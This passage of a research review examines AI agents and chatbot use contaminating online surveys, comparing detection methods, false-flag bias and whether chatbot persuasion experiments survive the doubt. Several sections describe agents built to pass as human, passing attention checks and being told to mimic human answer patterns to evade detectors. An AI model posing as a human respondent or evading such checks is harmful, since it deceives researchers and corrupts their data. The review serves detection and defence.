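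Detectors add their own errors. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (Rilla and colleagues, 2026) reports that 45% of participants in a Prolific pilot study copied or pasted something on a page with an open question. This is an upper limit on how many used a chatbot by copying and pasting, since people also copy text to translate it or look up a word. For this reason, Xu and Malkin did not treat a single copy or paste as enough evidence of chatbot use. In the four versions of their survey that allowed pasting, 31% of participants copied or pasted at least once.

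### The dispute over Westwood's warning

Westwood's 2025 paper described large language models as a potential existential threat to online survey research. His AI respondent got past nearly all the usual checks, according to Dartmouth's *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study* (2026). The paper showed that a coherent answer no longer guarantees a human respondent, but it did not measure how many respondents on any panel were AI.

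In *Will online behavioral research follow the fate of online survey research?* (2026), Van der Stigchel, Strauch and colleagues extended the warning to experiments that measure reaction times. They suggested that bots might already be in one of their own Prolific datasets, because the response times had an odd distribution and an unusual pattern from trial to trial. In *Online behavioral studies are safe for now* (2026), Chetverikov reanalysed the dataset and compared it with data from a similar task that people had done offline. He concluded that the suspicion was unfounded and that building a bot for a single task would not be profitable.

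In *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI* (2026), Van der Stigchel and colleagues accepted the criticism of their evidence and called Chetverikov's demonstration convincing, but they also released videos of bots completing three typical experiments. They had built these bots only by writing prompts, which undercuts the argument about cost. Like Westwood, they proved that bots can do the task but had no evidence that any had done so for pay.

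Westwood and Samuel Frederick tried to supply that evidence in a 2026 letter to PNAS. They looked for unusual typing speeds and pasting on one platform and estimated AI use at 4.4%. They also projected that this much contamination could inflate a result by 2.3 percentage points. That is possible but rather extreme, because under the mixture formula the effect on AI respondents would have to exceed the effect on people by about 52 points. In Westwood's military strike experiment the gap was 24 points, which at 4.4% would add 1.1 points. At the 1% that Sehgal and colleagues observed, even a gap of 52 points would add only half a point.

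Rothschild and colleagues posted a reply online after PNAS rejected it in May 2026. They objected that Westwood and Frederick had not published their questionnaire, sampling method or analysis, so nobody could tell whether the 4.4% measured AI use. They also argued that the figure was probably inflated, because nothing indicated that the pair had first used the standard methods of discouraging AI. The objection about missing materials is sound, but the one about deterrence is weaker, since Asher and colleagues found twice as much outsourced text on Prolific after trying to deter it.

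The reply contains no new data. Its claim that the danger is overstated rests mostly on the difference between completing one survey and remaining in a panel, and the best support for the claim comes from the study by Gordon and colleagues. Gordon and Rothschild worked on both the reply and that study, so the two are not independent, and both men have ties to Prolific. Their record is not one-sided, though, since they also worked on the experiment with scientific abstracts, which produced the highest estimate of AI use on Prolific.

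The results from Zhang and colleagues support parts of both positions. On Prolific, few respondents failed the study's tests, and experts who did not know the tests in advance never built an agent that passed. But several other panels had failure rates above 10%, which is too high to ignore even if many of the failures came from people. These rates could also change soon. Gordon told Retraction Watch that he used to feel fairly confident predicting the next year of online sampling, but that he would no longer feel so confident about the next couple of months.

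## Do attention checks and AI detectors tell people from machines?

Attention checks cannot tell people from language models, because the models pass them more often than people do. Some newer methods caught most of the AI agents that researchers tested in 2025 and 2026, but these catch rates may not last as agents improve. Detectors also flag some people as machines by mistake, and this happens more often to certain groups.

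### What attention checks measure

An attention check is a survey item with a known right answer, such as an instruction to choose "strongly agree" in the middle of a list of opinions. Researchers introduced these items to find people who click through a survey without reading it. Their answers are mostly noise, so dropping them makes a real effect easier to detect. The checks also stop scripted bots that tick options at random. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* explains that online researchers have treated careful, coherent answers as good data for two decades. This was reasonable while only an attentive person could produce such answers.

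In 2025 Westwood took 20 attention checks from four earlier papers, one of them on detecting AI, and gave them to the o4-mini system that had guessed the hypotheses of political science experiments. The system answered each check 300 times, each time with a new persona, and made 10 errors in 6,000 trials, a pass rate of 99.8%. Nine of the checks tested reading comprehension and eight tested whether the respondent followed an instruction, and language models do both well. The system also passed every trap question, a kind of attention check that asks whether the respondent has done something almost nobody has, such as visiting the moon.

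People fail attention checks more often than AI agents do. Arbel and Hoffman (2026), in *Generative Gap Filling*, asked about 500 people on Prolific to guess missing terms in contracts, and dropped 34 of them (7%) for failing an attention check. If 10% of a sample are agents that always pass and 7% of the people fail, dropping everyone who fails raises the agents' share from 10% to 10.7%.

Westwood tested whether the model could answer survey questions. Most answers came directly from the model, without the software that fills in survey pages. Westwood showed the whole process working on an isolated test survey but never tried it on a live panel, so the test doesn't show whether the model could take part in a real survey unnoticed. *A Framework for Detecting AI Agents in Online Research* covers part of this gap with 526 runs by agents that operated the survey page themselves, including OpenAI's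 ChatGPT Agent and Google's Project Mariner. Ordinary attention checks caught 2.3% of these runs.

Newer models are unlikely to do worse on these checks than o4-mini, which was a small model even in 2025. A finding that agents fail some other test is more likely to go out of date, because the next model may pass it.

Failing an attention check is also poor evidence that a respondent is a bot. According to the Association for Psychological Science, Webb and Tangney concluded that almost none of their respondents were human, partly because they counted everyone who failed a check as a bot. Language models hardly ever fail these checks, so a failure today more likely comes from a careless person or a simple script.

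Some careless people also use AI. In the drone survey by Xu and Malkin, 67% of the participants they suspected of using a chatbot answered a multiple-choice comprehension question correctly, compared with 91% of the others. ChatGPT 5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 all answered it correctly. Xu and Malkin think the suspected participants took their written answers from a chatbot and clicked through the rest themselves. Most of these participants came from MTurk, where careless answers were common anyway, so the platform may explain as much of the gap as AI use does. Attention checks are still useful for finding careless people, but passing one is not evidence that a participant is human.

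### Questions that people and machines answer differently

One way to expose a machine is to set a task that language models can do easily but most people cannot. Survey researchers call this a "reverse shibboleth". Westwood used six, including writing a program in FORTRAN, an old programming language, and quoting the US Constitution exactly. The AI respondent declined in 97.7% of trials. Its refusal rate was lowest for a calculus problem, at 88.3%. Westwood had used tasks of this kind while developing the system's instructions, so the system may do less well on unfamiliar ones.

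The respondent did name 74.8% of the US state capitals correctly, which Westwood considered too high for a typical person. But flagging everyone with a high score would also remove people who are good at geography.

The reverse approach is to find tasks that people do easily and machines do badly. *A Framework for Detecting AI Agents in Online Research* describes six "cognitive traps" that exploit known weaknesses in how AI models process images. The traps caught 97.1% of the 526 agent runs that had mostly passed the ordinary attention checks. AI models are quickly getting better at processing images, so researchers would need to repeat this test on current agents before relying on the traps.

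A video check works in a similar way. The respondent watches a short clip in which four numbers appear one after another, then types them in, according to the *Data Quality Hub*, a website created by Celebi, Exley and colleagues for comparing survey panels. Their study, *The Collection of High-Quality Online Data* (2026), compared online participants with AI agents and with people in a laboratory. Arbel and Hoffman report that in its March 2026 version, 98% of Prolific respondents passed the video check, compared with 17% of 240 agent runs.

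These figures also put an upper bound on the share of such agents in the Prolific sample. About 2% of respondents failed, and the tested agents failed 83% of the time. Even if every failure came from an agent, agents would have made up only about 2.4% of the sample. This bound applies only to agents like the ones tested. Westwood had written five months earlier that models handled video checks easily, so a custom-built agent might pass far more often than 17% of the time.

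Researchers can also ask respondents whether they are using AI. In February 2026, Xu and Malkin ran browser agents from Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini) and Perplexity through their survey 270 times. Gemini refused to complete it in all 90 of its runs. Claude and Perplexity completed 63 surveys between them and reported using AI in 61. When the researchers asked participants not to use AI, Claude refused all 30 times and Perplexity completed 7 of 30 surveys.

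Westwood's AI respondent, by contrast, gave the human answer every time a question asked humans to type one number and language models another. Xu and Malkin gave consumer products brief requests, while Westwood had set up a system to pass as a person. A direct question takes almost no effort to include and can catch an agent whose owner took no precautions, but it won't catch one built for fraud.

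### Keystrokes and pasted text

A survey page can record how text is entered in an answer box as well as the text itself. The *Data Quality Hub* counts an answer as typed only if the page recorded at least one keystroke, no pasting and no sudden jump of more than 50 characters. A second check requires a median gap of more than 75 milliseconds between keystrokes. Anyone who fails it is typing faster than about 160 words a minute, which very few people can do. Asher, Gold and colleagues relied on this kind of evidence in their Prolific study.

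Xu and Malkin designed their copy-and-paste rule to ignore innocent pasting, such as minor edits of under ten words. The rule and participants' own admissions together flagged 46 of the 199 participants who could paste.

The researchers then checked whether other signals could identify the suspected AI users. Classifying participants by how often they switched browser tabs was right 79.9% of the time, but calling everyone human would have been right 77% of the time. The number of mouse clicks was nearly the same in both groups, at 72 and 69. The suspected AI users took a median of about ten minutes to finish, compared with six for the others, although this difference could be due to chance. Removing the fastest respondents would have missed most of them.

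Nobody knows how many of the 46 used a chatbot, so Xu and Malkin could not calculate true error rates. Someone who writes answers in a separate document and pastes them in could be flagged by mistake. Someone who retypes a chatbot's answer would leave an ordinary record, though retyping saves little effort. Xu and Malkin also tried blocking copy and paste for 51 MTurk workers. They estimated that at least 27.5% still used AI, and 29.4% gave useless or irrelevant answers. Blocking also removes the pasting record, which was their best evidence.

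Browser agents leave different traces from people who paste. In the February 2026 tests, the page recorded text from Perplexity's agent as pasted. Claude's agent produced no keyboard events, which is suspicious when a long answer appears. These traces can disappear with a software update.

Even a reliable typing record can show only that a participant wrote their own explanation, not who chose the rating on a slider.

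### Detectors of AI-written text

Some researchers look for AI in the wording of the answers. In the drone survey, two of the researchers rated every response for signs of AI. They judged 11 of the 46 suspects to be genuine and suspected six participants whom the other evidence had not flagged. Questions with no single right answer helped, such as whom participants would like to have dinner with. Sixteen of the suspects named a scientist, compared with one of the other participants. People more often chose a relative, a friend or a performer. These differences reflect the chatbots of mid-2025 and may not hold for later ones.

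*Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (Wang, Mamaev and Leckie, 2026) tested automatic detectors on ASURRE, a collection of human and machine survey answers. The human answers came from three surveys completed before 2020, so current language models cannot have written them. A model wrote some of the machine answers from the question alone and produced others by polishing a person's answer. The rest came from an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which completed the survey while imitating a particular respondent, using a persona that described that person's writing style and interests.

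The table shows how well the detectors ranked AI responses above human ones, with 0.5 as chance and 1 as perfect.

| Method and type of AI use | Doctoral students, 2019 | Social media survey, 2017 | Mental health in technology, 2017–18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best text detector, whole answers | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.81 |
| Best text detector, polished answers | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Best text detector, agent with persona | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
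| Answer patterns, agent with persona | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.89 |

The first three rows make text detectors look better than they would be in practice. They give the result from the best of six detectors for each case, and a researcher with a new survey would not know in advance which would do best. Even the best detector was only a little better than guessing when an agent had a persona.

The method in the last row compares respondents' whole sets of answers rather than the wording of individual answers. It uses four features: the length of the shortest answer, how much the lengths vary, how closely the answers stick to the questions, and how many questions the respondent answers. In the mental health survey, agents typically answered 10 open questions and people 2. In the survey of doctoral students, the shortest answer was typically 6 words long for agents and 2 for people.

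To score a new respondent, the method needs at least five responses that certainly came from people. For each feature, it calculates:

*score = (respondent's value − median of the verified people) / typical distance of those people from their median*

For features on which AI tends to score lower than people, such as variation in length, it reverses the sign. The respondent's final score is the highest of the four, so one very unusual feature is enough to mark the respondent as suspicious.

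This method scored an average of 0.82 across the three surveys against agents with no further instructions. The average fell to 0.66 when Wang and colleagues told the agents to behave more like people on some of these features. In the social media survey, the score fell to 0.56, below that of the best text detector.

A detector with a good average score may also catch few agents at a tolerable error rate. When set to wrongly flag 5% of people, the pattern method caught 27.7% of the agents and the best text detectors caught 12.0%. At a 1% error rate, they caught 15.5% and 4.5%. If agents made up 1% of a sample, about 95% of the respondents flagged by the pattern method at the 5% setting would be people.

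The pattern method also needs several open questions. When Wang and colleagues removed half of the questions, its average score fell from 0.75 to 0.66. A survey that measures opinions with sliders and ends with one comment box would give the method almost nothing to compare. Participants who debate a chatbot each type several messages, so a similar method might work in those experiments, but Wang and colleagues didn't test it on conversations.

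A clean result from a text detector can also mean little if many participants wrote nothing for it to check. Arbel and Hoffman ran the detector Pangram on all 456 optional comments from their participants, and it classified every one as human. But only about half of the participants wrote a comment. In Xu and Malkin's tests, the agents left an optional comment in just 7 of the 63 surveys they completed, so Pangram would have had no text to check from most agents of that kind.

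### Devices, networks and account histories

Prolific's browser check, launched in February 2026 according to Bradley's open letter *AI agent debate*, examines the software behind the answers rather than the answers themselves. It made no errors in a trial in which ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Perplexity and an agent built by Prolific each completed the survey 25 times, Retraction Watch reports.

The test made no errors in 125 runs, but even if those runs had been independent, the true error rate could be as high as 2.4%, at the 95% confidence level. They were not independent, since 25 runs by the same agent probably leave the same traces, so the trial is closer to a test of five agents than of 125. The people in it also had high approval ratings, so they may have been more experienced and have used more conventional equipment than newer members. Prolific's *Authenticity checks* reports that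 the company compared the test with six other methods, including attention checks and consistency checks.

Network data can show where a connection comes from. Some agents run on a company's servers and connect from data-centre addresses. Arbel and Hoffman report that Celebi and colleagues found almost no such addresses among their Prolific respondents. This is good evidence against agents hosted on servers, but an agent running in a participant's browser uses the participant's home connection.

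Other checks on the *Data Quality Hub* look for duplicates, such as two responses from one device or five from the same coordinates. They are meant to find one person with many accounts, whether or not that person uses AI. They can also flag students in a dormitory or members of a family who share a computer.

Researchers who can't see a participant's device often rely on the account's history, but the records that Sehgal and colleagues examined show that an account's approval rating does little to reveal AI help. Westwood recommends that panels disclose how many surveys each member has completed in the past day, week and month, and whether anyone has reported the member for using AI. A very high number might reveal an agent, but only the panel company can count all the surveys a member completes.

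Panels can also check that an account still belongs to the person who opened it. Prolific's *Product Updates* describes surprise checks in which members have one hour to record a live video selfie, which the company compares with their identity document. Someone who bought an account would probably fail, but a real owner who uses an agent would pass.

### Who gets flagged by mistake

Survey workers who are wrongly flagged can lose their pay and access to future studies. Wrong flags can also change a study's results if some groups are flagged more often than others. *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated* (Chambers and Kelley, 2026) looked for such a difference in about 60,000 Reddit posts. Autistic students and academics had complained of being falsely accused of using AI, and some suspected that their formal or repetitive style resembled AI writing. The study compared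 posts from 13 forums about autism with posts from 12 general forums on similar personal topics.

The detector flagged 1.9% of posts from the autism forums and 1.5% of the others. It was more likely to flag shorter posts, so Chambers and Kelley repeated the test with every post cut to 300 words. The rates were then 1.7% and 1.2%, so length did not explain the gap.

The gap is statistically significant but small, at about one extra false alarm for every 200 posts. It may understate the real difference, because some people on the autism forums are not autistic and some on the general forums are. AI could also have written some of the flagged posts, in which case those flags were correct. The study used only one detector, which OpenAI released in 2019 to recognise text from its model GPT-2. The study is good evidence that a detector can wrongly flag one group's writing more often than another's,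 but it doesn't show how large the gap is for detectors in use today.

Chambers and Kelley also cite a 2023 study by Liang and colleagues, which found that several detectors were more likely to flag people writing in a second language. Turnitin, which sells a detector, replied that its product showed this bias only in texts under 300 words. Answers to open survey questions are rarely that long, so the bias could still affect survey research.

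Westwood warns that harder checks, such as logic puzzles and difficult language tasks, would also exclude people with less education, non-native speakers and people who dislike mental effort. A check that depends on sight or fast typing can exclude disabled people too.

How much wrongful exclusions change the result of a persuasion study depends on how differently the excluded people respond. Suppose that second-language speakers make up 20% of a sample and that an argument moves them by 6 points and everyone else by 2. The average effect is 2.8 points. If a check wrongly removes 20% of the second-language speakers and 2% of the others, second-language speakers fall to 17% of the sample and the average effect falls only to 2.7 points. The loss matters more when researchers want to measure the effect on second-language speakers themselves, because those who remain are the ones who coped best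 with the check.

Exclusion can do much more damage in a study of a small group. *Me, Myself, and My Voice* (2026) surveyed people who use devices to speak for them, and received 692 responses through public links. Many appeared to come from people outside this community, and others looked AI-generated. Removing the obvious cases left 82 respondents, whom the researchers asked for proof, such as a photograph of their speech device or evidence of membership in an organisation. Only 53 stayed in the study. The researchers acknowledge that some of the other 29 may have been genuine users who could not or did not want to provide proof. If all 29 were genuine, this last step removed more than a third of the real participants.

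Researchers can reduce this harm by examining flagged responses more closely instead of excluding them automatically. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of software developers published in November, used language models to search for suspicious responses but excluded none on a model's judgement alone. One of these searches flagged 14 responses, all of which simpler automated rules had already flagged. Where the participants came from made a much larger difference. After all their screening, the researchers kept 79 of 91 responses from Prolific, but only 124 of 492 from an open link they had shared with developer communities.

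## Do the large chatbot persuasion experiments survive this doubt?

Most of them do. Five sets of panel experiments supply the main evidence that conversations with chatbots change people's opinions, and in nearly all of them bots are not a plausible explanation for the whole effect. The exception is a 2024 experiment with American voters, where the effect was so small that a few per cent of very suggestible AI respondents could account for most of it.

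### What the experiments found

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) is the largest of these experiments, with 76,977 British adults recruited from Prolific between December 2024 and May 2025. Participants rated a political position on a scale from 0 to 100, and most then talked to one of 19 language models that tried to persuade them. On average, the models moved opinions 9.4 points towards the side they argued for, compared with a control group that had no such conversation. Participants who had disagreed at the start moved 15.2 points.

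*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, Nature, 2025) reports tests of chatbots before three national elections. In the American experiment, 2,306 people exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. About half came from Prolific and half from another panel, CloudResearch Connect. Everyone talked to one of the two chatbots, so the effect is the gap between the two groups, which was 3.0 points on a scale from 0 (strong support for Harris) to 100 (strong support for Trump).

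The effects were larger in Canada (1,530 participants) and Poland (2,118). When the chatbots could use facts, each moved people about 5 points towards its candidate, so the two groups ended up about 10 points apart.

In the immigration experiment from *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, the chatbot raised support for pro-immigration policies by 0.36 points on a five-point scale (9.1 points on a scale from 0 to 100) compared with an unrelated video, and the teacher's recorded appeal raised it by 0.35. A second experiment, with 5,267 participants and three political issues, replaced the teacher with campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds, which were slightly more persuasive than the chatbot.

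The main result of the quiz experiment by Liu and colleagues, which is also cited under Philipp Schoenegger's name, is that Claude outperformed paid human persuaders by 7.6 percentage points. Of the 1,242 participants, 354 were the persuaders.

A more recent paper, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), reports the most demanding contest between AI and people. Its four experiments ran from October 2025 to May 2026 with 6,923 people from Prolific. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, and canvassers from a British fundraising firm. In the first two experiments, AI moved opinions on British policy by 13.9 points compared with a chat about a neutral topic. The debaters moved them by 8.3 points, and by 9.7 after two four-hour coaching sessions with the AI that had beaten them. In the last experiment,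 participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and the canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

### How the researchers checked their participants

The published checks were mostly designed to find careless people. Lin and colleagues used an attention check in the American experiment and repeated the analysis without the 65 people who failed it. The effect was still 2.98 points, but this does little to rule out AI respondents, which pass such checks more often than people do.

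In the Science study, everyone had to pass a short writing test and then explain their opinion in a text box. The 2026 experiments used GPT-4 to check whether participants were engaged enough to take part. These checks would stop a simple script but probably not a language model.

The 2026 experiments also disabled copying and pasting, which removes the easiest way for a participant to relay a chatbot's words, but an agent that types its answers would get around this. Liu and colleagues relied on a warning that they would exclude anyone who used AI. The immigration paper reports tests of whether its groups were alike at the start and equally likely to drop out, but the groups would pass both tests if bots were spread evenly across them.

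The dates of the experiments are more reassuring than the checks. Products that could complete a survey by themselves were not widely available until after the summer of 2025, and by then all the studies except the 2026 one had collected the data discussed here. However, a skilled programmer could have built such an agent earlier, as Westwood did, and participants could already consult ChatGPT.

Bots could also distort a comparison if people left during long conversations and bots stayed. A referee raised drop-outs in the Nature article's peer review file, *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*. In the American experiment, 2,457 participants answered the opening questions and 2,306 of them finished. Lin and colleagues found no sign that drop-out differed between the groups. In the Science study and the 2026 experiments, at most 5% left after the treatment began. If 3.7% of participants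 were bots and the 5% who left were all people, the bots' share would rise only to 3.9%.

### How strongly would AI respondents have to react?

Suppose that the arguments had no effect on people at all. The mixture formula then gives the reaction that AI respondents would need to produce the published result:

*reaction needed = measured effect / contamination share*

If bots made up 1% of the sample, which is consistent with both the ChatGPT histories and the browser checks on Prolific, their answers would have to shift by 298 points to produce even the smallest of these effects alone. That is impossible on a scale from 0 to 100.

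The table uses less favourable shares, from the tests by Zhang and colleagues. The share is 3.7% for Prolific and 6.1% for the American voters. The second is higher because half of that sample came from CloudResearch Connect, which did worse. Both shares are probably too high for these experiments, since the tests also catch people who paste text, and Zhang and colleagues ran them after agents had become common. The last two columns assume that AI respondents moved 34 points, as Westwood's did in the military strike experiment. All effects are in points out of 100.

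| Comparison | Measured effect | Reaction needed to explain all of it | Share of AI respondents needed if they moved 34 points | Effect on people if AI respondents moved 34 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American voters, pro-Trump or pro-Harris chatbot | 3.0 | 49 | 9% | 1.0 |
| Science study, chatbot or no persuasion | 9.4 | 254 | 28% | 8.5 |
| Immigration, chatbot or unrelated video | 9.1 | 245 | 27% | 8.1 |
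| Quiz, Claude or human persuader | 7.6 | 206 | 22% | 6.6 |
| British policy 2026, AI or neutral chat | 13.9 | 376 | 41% | 13.1 |
| Donations 2026, AI or neutral chat | 21.3 | 576 | 63% | 20.8 |

In every row but the first, the reaction needed is more than 100 points, so AI respondents could not have produced the whole effect, however suggestible they were. A harsher test is to assume that 9% of participants were AI, which is the share of Prolific users in the study by Asher, Gold and colleagues who submitted text they could not have typed. The Science study would then need a reaction of 104 points and the immigration experiment one of 101, both still impossible. The quiz result would need 85 points, which is arithmetically possible but would require AI quiz takers to give in to Claude almost every time and almost never to human persuaders.

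In the American experiment, by contrast, a gap of 49 points would arise if AI respondents moved about 24 points towards whichever candidate their chatbot supported. In the study by Doudkin and colleagues, invented personas moved almost 19 points on environmental intentions. If AI respondents had moved that far in each direction and made up 6.1% of the American sample, they would have produced 2.3 of the 3.0 points, and the effect on people would be only about 0.7 points.

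Models posing as voters probably would not shift their answers so far. A model playing a committed Trump voter may change its stated opinion of Trump less than a persona changes its recycling plans. It might still give the answers the researchers want, if it can infer what those are. Nature Asia (2025) reported that participants in the Nature experiments knew the AI would try to persuade them. According to the supplement, however, the researchers told American participants that the AI was neutral and revealed its instructions only afterwards. A language model could still infer the purpose from being asked for the same opinion twice.

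The estimated effect on people depends more on the share of AI participants than on how strongly they react. If only 1% of the American sample was AI, the effect on humans would be 2.6 points, assuming the same suggestible personas. The researchers recruited these voters in late summer 2024, when few ready-made agents existed, so the true share was probably closer to 1% than to 6%.

Bots alone could have produced the effects measured in Canada and Poland only if they made up about a tenth of the sample, even if every bot had moved from one end of the scale to the other. If the bots had moved 34 points instead, they would have had to make up nearly a third.

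### Do the responses look human?

Within the data, follow-up surveys provide the best evidence that the effects are on people. An AI agent normally starts each survey without memory of earlier ones. Unless its operator has saved a record of the conversation, what a chatbot told it should not change its answers a month later. An effect that persists at follow-up is therefore more likely to come from people.

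In the Science study, 36% to 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o, or roughly 4 points, remained after a month. In the immigration experiment, 57% of the chatbot's effect remained after five weeks among the 3,412 participants who returned. The effect of the teacher's video faded at the same rate.

Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their 2026 participants again in September, five to ten months after the conversations about policy. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The researchers argue that inattention or a wish to please them can't easily explain an effect that lasts for months. This is a good argument about the remaining 1.9 points, but the follow-up can't show whether the other 11 disappeared because people forgot, because they had only been polite, or because some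 participants were bots that kept no record of the conversation.

The follow-up covered 2,782 of the 4,055 people in the policy experiments. Among those who returned, AI's immediate effect had been 12.9 points, close to the 13.9 in the first two experiments. If short-lived bot accounts had produced most of the original effect, it should have been much smaller among accounts that were still answering surveys months later, although a carefully run agent account could have lasted that long too.

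The follow-up of American voters is weaker evidence than it looks. Lin and colleagues report that about a third of each person's immediate change was still present more than a month later. They calculated this by using the change during the first session to predict the change at follow-up, adjusting for the person's first answer. But the same calculation can give a high figure when nobody has been persuaded. Suppose that people's opinions never change and their slider answers vary randomly by a few points. The answer at the end of the first session still helps to predict the answer at follow-up, because two imprecise measurements of an opinion are better than one. If the random variation is small compared with the differences between people, the calculated persistence is nearly a half. An AI respondent that replays the same persona with some random variation would also produce this pattern.

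Comparing the randomly assigned groups at follow-up avoids the problem. By then, the gap between them in candidate preference was about a quarter of its original size and not statistically significant. The share intending to vote for Harris was still 3 points higher in the group that had talked to the pro-Harris chatbot, but there was no such difference in the intention to vote for Trump. The follow-up can't confirm a lasting change, but with 84% of the sample returning and an effect this small, it could easily have missed one.

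The differences between countries are also consistent with human respondents. Americans had heard about Trump for years, and a referee noted that people often assume opinions of him are hard to change. The Canadian and Polish candidates were less familiar, so voters had more to learn from a chatbot. But a language model was also trained on far more text about Trump than about Karol Nawrocki, one of the two Polish candidates in the experiment, so its answers may change less when it poses as an American partisan. The differences could also arise because the experiments took place at different times and used different AI models.

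Prior opinions affected the results of every experiment that reported them in detail. According to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, Harris voters who talked to the pro-Trump chatbot moved almost four points towards him, while chatbots had little effect on people who already agreed with them. In the 2026 experiments, 48% of participants who had opposed a policy supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to human persuaders. People would behave this way, but part of the pattern comes from the scale. Somebody who starts at 95 on a 100-point scale can rise only 5 points, and the same limit applies to an AI respondent with a strongly partisan persona.

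Some results rule out simple scripts. When Lin and colleagues told the chatbots to avoid facts and evidence, the effect fell by about half in Canada, and in Poland the shift towards Nawrocki fell from 5.2 points to 0.4. But a language model can also react to the quality of an argument and keep up a consistent persona, so none of these patterns is enough by itself to show that the subjects were people.

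How participants used their time and money is harder to explain if they were bots run only for profit. In the Science study, people could leave after two exchanges and still receive the full fee, yet they stayed for seven on average. An agent told to finish quickly would have left. In the donation experiment, an operator seeking profit would want its agents to keep the £1. Agents that kept it regardless of whom they had talked to would have made AI look less persuasive than it was.

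A similar argument applies to the quiz. Participants earned money for correct answers, so anyone who secretly used a chatbot probably did so to look them up, which would make them harder to mislead. Claude cut accuracy by 15 points when it argued for wrong answers, and hidden AI use would probably have reduced this effect. The argument is weaker for the forecasting questions, whose answers nobody could look up.

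### Which results are most exposed?

The Science study's finding that chatbots persuade people holds up, and its estimate of the effect's size is fairly secure. If AI respondents made up 3.7% of the sample, the effect on humans would be 8.5 points if the AI respondents moved 34 points and 9.8 if they ignored the arguments. The study's comparisons between chatbots vary more in how secure they are. A newer version of GPT-4o beat an older one by 3.5 points. For AI respondents to account for that whole gap, the newer version would have had to move them 95 points more than the older one did. A prompt that told the models to supply facts beat a basic prompt by 2.3 points, which would require a 62-point difference among AI respondents.

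Personalised arguments, however, were only 0.43 points more persuasive. AI respondents could produce this difference by moving 12 points more after a personalised conversation than after an ordinary one, so the evidence that personalisation helps at all is fragile. The conclusion that it doesn't help much is safer, because AI respondents would have to move 66 points less after a personalised conversation to hide a true benefit of 3 points.

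The evidence that chatbots had an effect is equally secure in the immigration experiments, but the comparison with human speakers depends on whether AI respondents can follow a video. If AI respondents made up 3.7% of the sample, ignored the video and moved 34 points in the chat, they would add 0.05 points to the chatbot's effect on the five-point scale and nothing to the teacher's. Correcting for this would put the chatbot slightly behind the teacher and widen the campaign advertisements' small lead in the second experiment. The correction would therefore strengthen the paper's main conclusion that chatbots have no clear advantage over existing campaign methods.

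Claude's overall lead in the quiz also survives, but its lead when both kinds of persuader argued for the right answer was already weak. It was only 3.5 points, and it stopped being significant once Liu and colleagues removed the easiest questions. It is harder to settle whether any of the human persuaders used chatbots. About 51% of quiz takers who had a human partner thought it was an AI, but this is poor evidence that persuaders used chatbots, because Liu and colleagues had told quiz takers that their partner might be an AI and many may have been guessing. If any persuaders did use chatbots, Claude's true lead over people was larger.

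The 2026 experiments protect that comparison better. The researchers knew who the debaters and canvassers were, blocked pasting, and prevented them from typing while they waited for a reply. AI's smallest lead, 4.1 points over the coached debaters, is too large for a 3.7% share of AI participants to explain. If the share were 9%, those participants would have to move 46 points further for an AI persuader than for a debater to explain the lead. A high share is easiest to imagine in this study because capable agents were available throughout.

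The researchers also found that the AI's lead disappeared when they limited it to messages as short and slow as the debaters', but this result is less certain. The confidence interval for the difference ran from −1.7 to 1.6 points. If AI participants moved 34 points further in response to one side than to the other, they would shift this comparison by about 1.3 points, enough to turn an exact tie into a small lead.

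Whether we can conclude that the chatbots persuaded American voters at all depends on assumptions about the panel. If 6.1% of respondents were AI, the effect on humans could be anywhere from 0.7 points, if the AI respondents were as suggestible as the invented personas, to 3.2 points, if they ignored the chatbots. If 1% were AI, the effect would be between 2.6 and 3.0 points. Sampling error adds about 0.8 points in either direction, so the effect is clearly above zero at the lower share but could be zero at the higher one.

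## Does removing suspected bots repair the estimate?

Removing suspected bots usually repairs the estimate only partly, and it can add a new error if researchers choose whom to remove based on behaviour after the treatment. Screening before random assignment avoids most of that risk. If some doubtful respondents remain, researchers can keep everyone in the data and calculate how far bots could have shifted the result.

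### Three ways of cleaning the same survey

Mercer (2026) describes in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* how Pew Research Center tried three screening methods on one sample. From 14 to 19 November 2024, shortly after the US presidential election, 11,114 American adults from an opt-in marketplace took a survey of about ten minutes. Pew let everyone finish, even if they failed checks, so it could compare the full data with the data each method would have kept.

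The first method used four trap questions, which asked whether respondents used a nonexistent social network called Fizzypress, had received payments in 2023 from a railway agency that closed in 1920, had visited the International Space Station, or had served on a type of icebreaker of which only two were ever built. It flagged as bogus anyone who said yes to at least one, which was 18% of the sample.

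The second was Sentry, a commercial service that asks respondents a few questions before the survey starts and inspects their device, location and browser. In this sample, 48% of respondents failed at least one of its checks. CloudResearch, which owns Sentry, also supplied the sample.

For the third, Pew asked respondents for their name and home address and looked for them in a commercial database of registered voters. Only 49% agreed to give their details, and Pew found 73% of those in the database. Keeping only the matched respondents would have removed 64% of the sample.

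| | No screening | Trap questions | Prescreening service | Voter-file matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents removed | 0% | 18% | 48% | 64% |
| Said yes to at least 10 of 15 questions | 7% | 1% | 2% | 12% |
| Gave a problematic open-ended answer | 12% | 7% | 5% | about 12% |
| Average order effect | 7 points | 3 points | 4 points | 9 points |
| Harris's lead over Trump | 0 points | 3 points | 6 points | 7 points |

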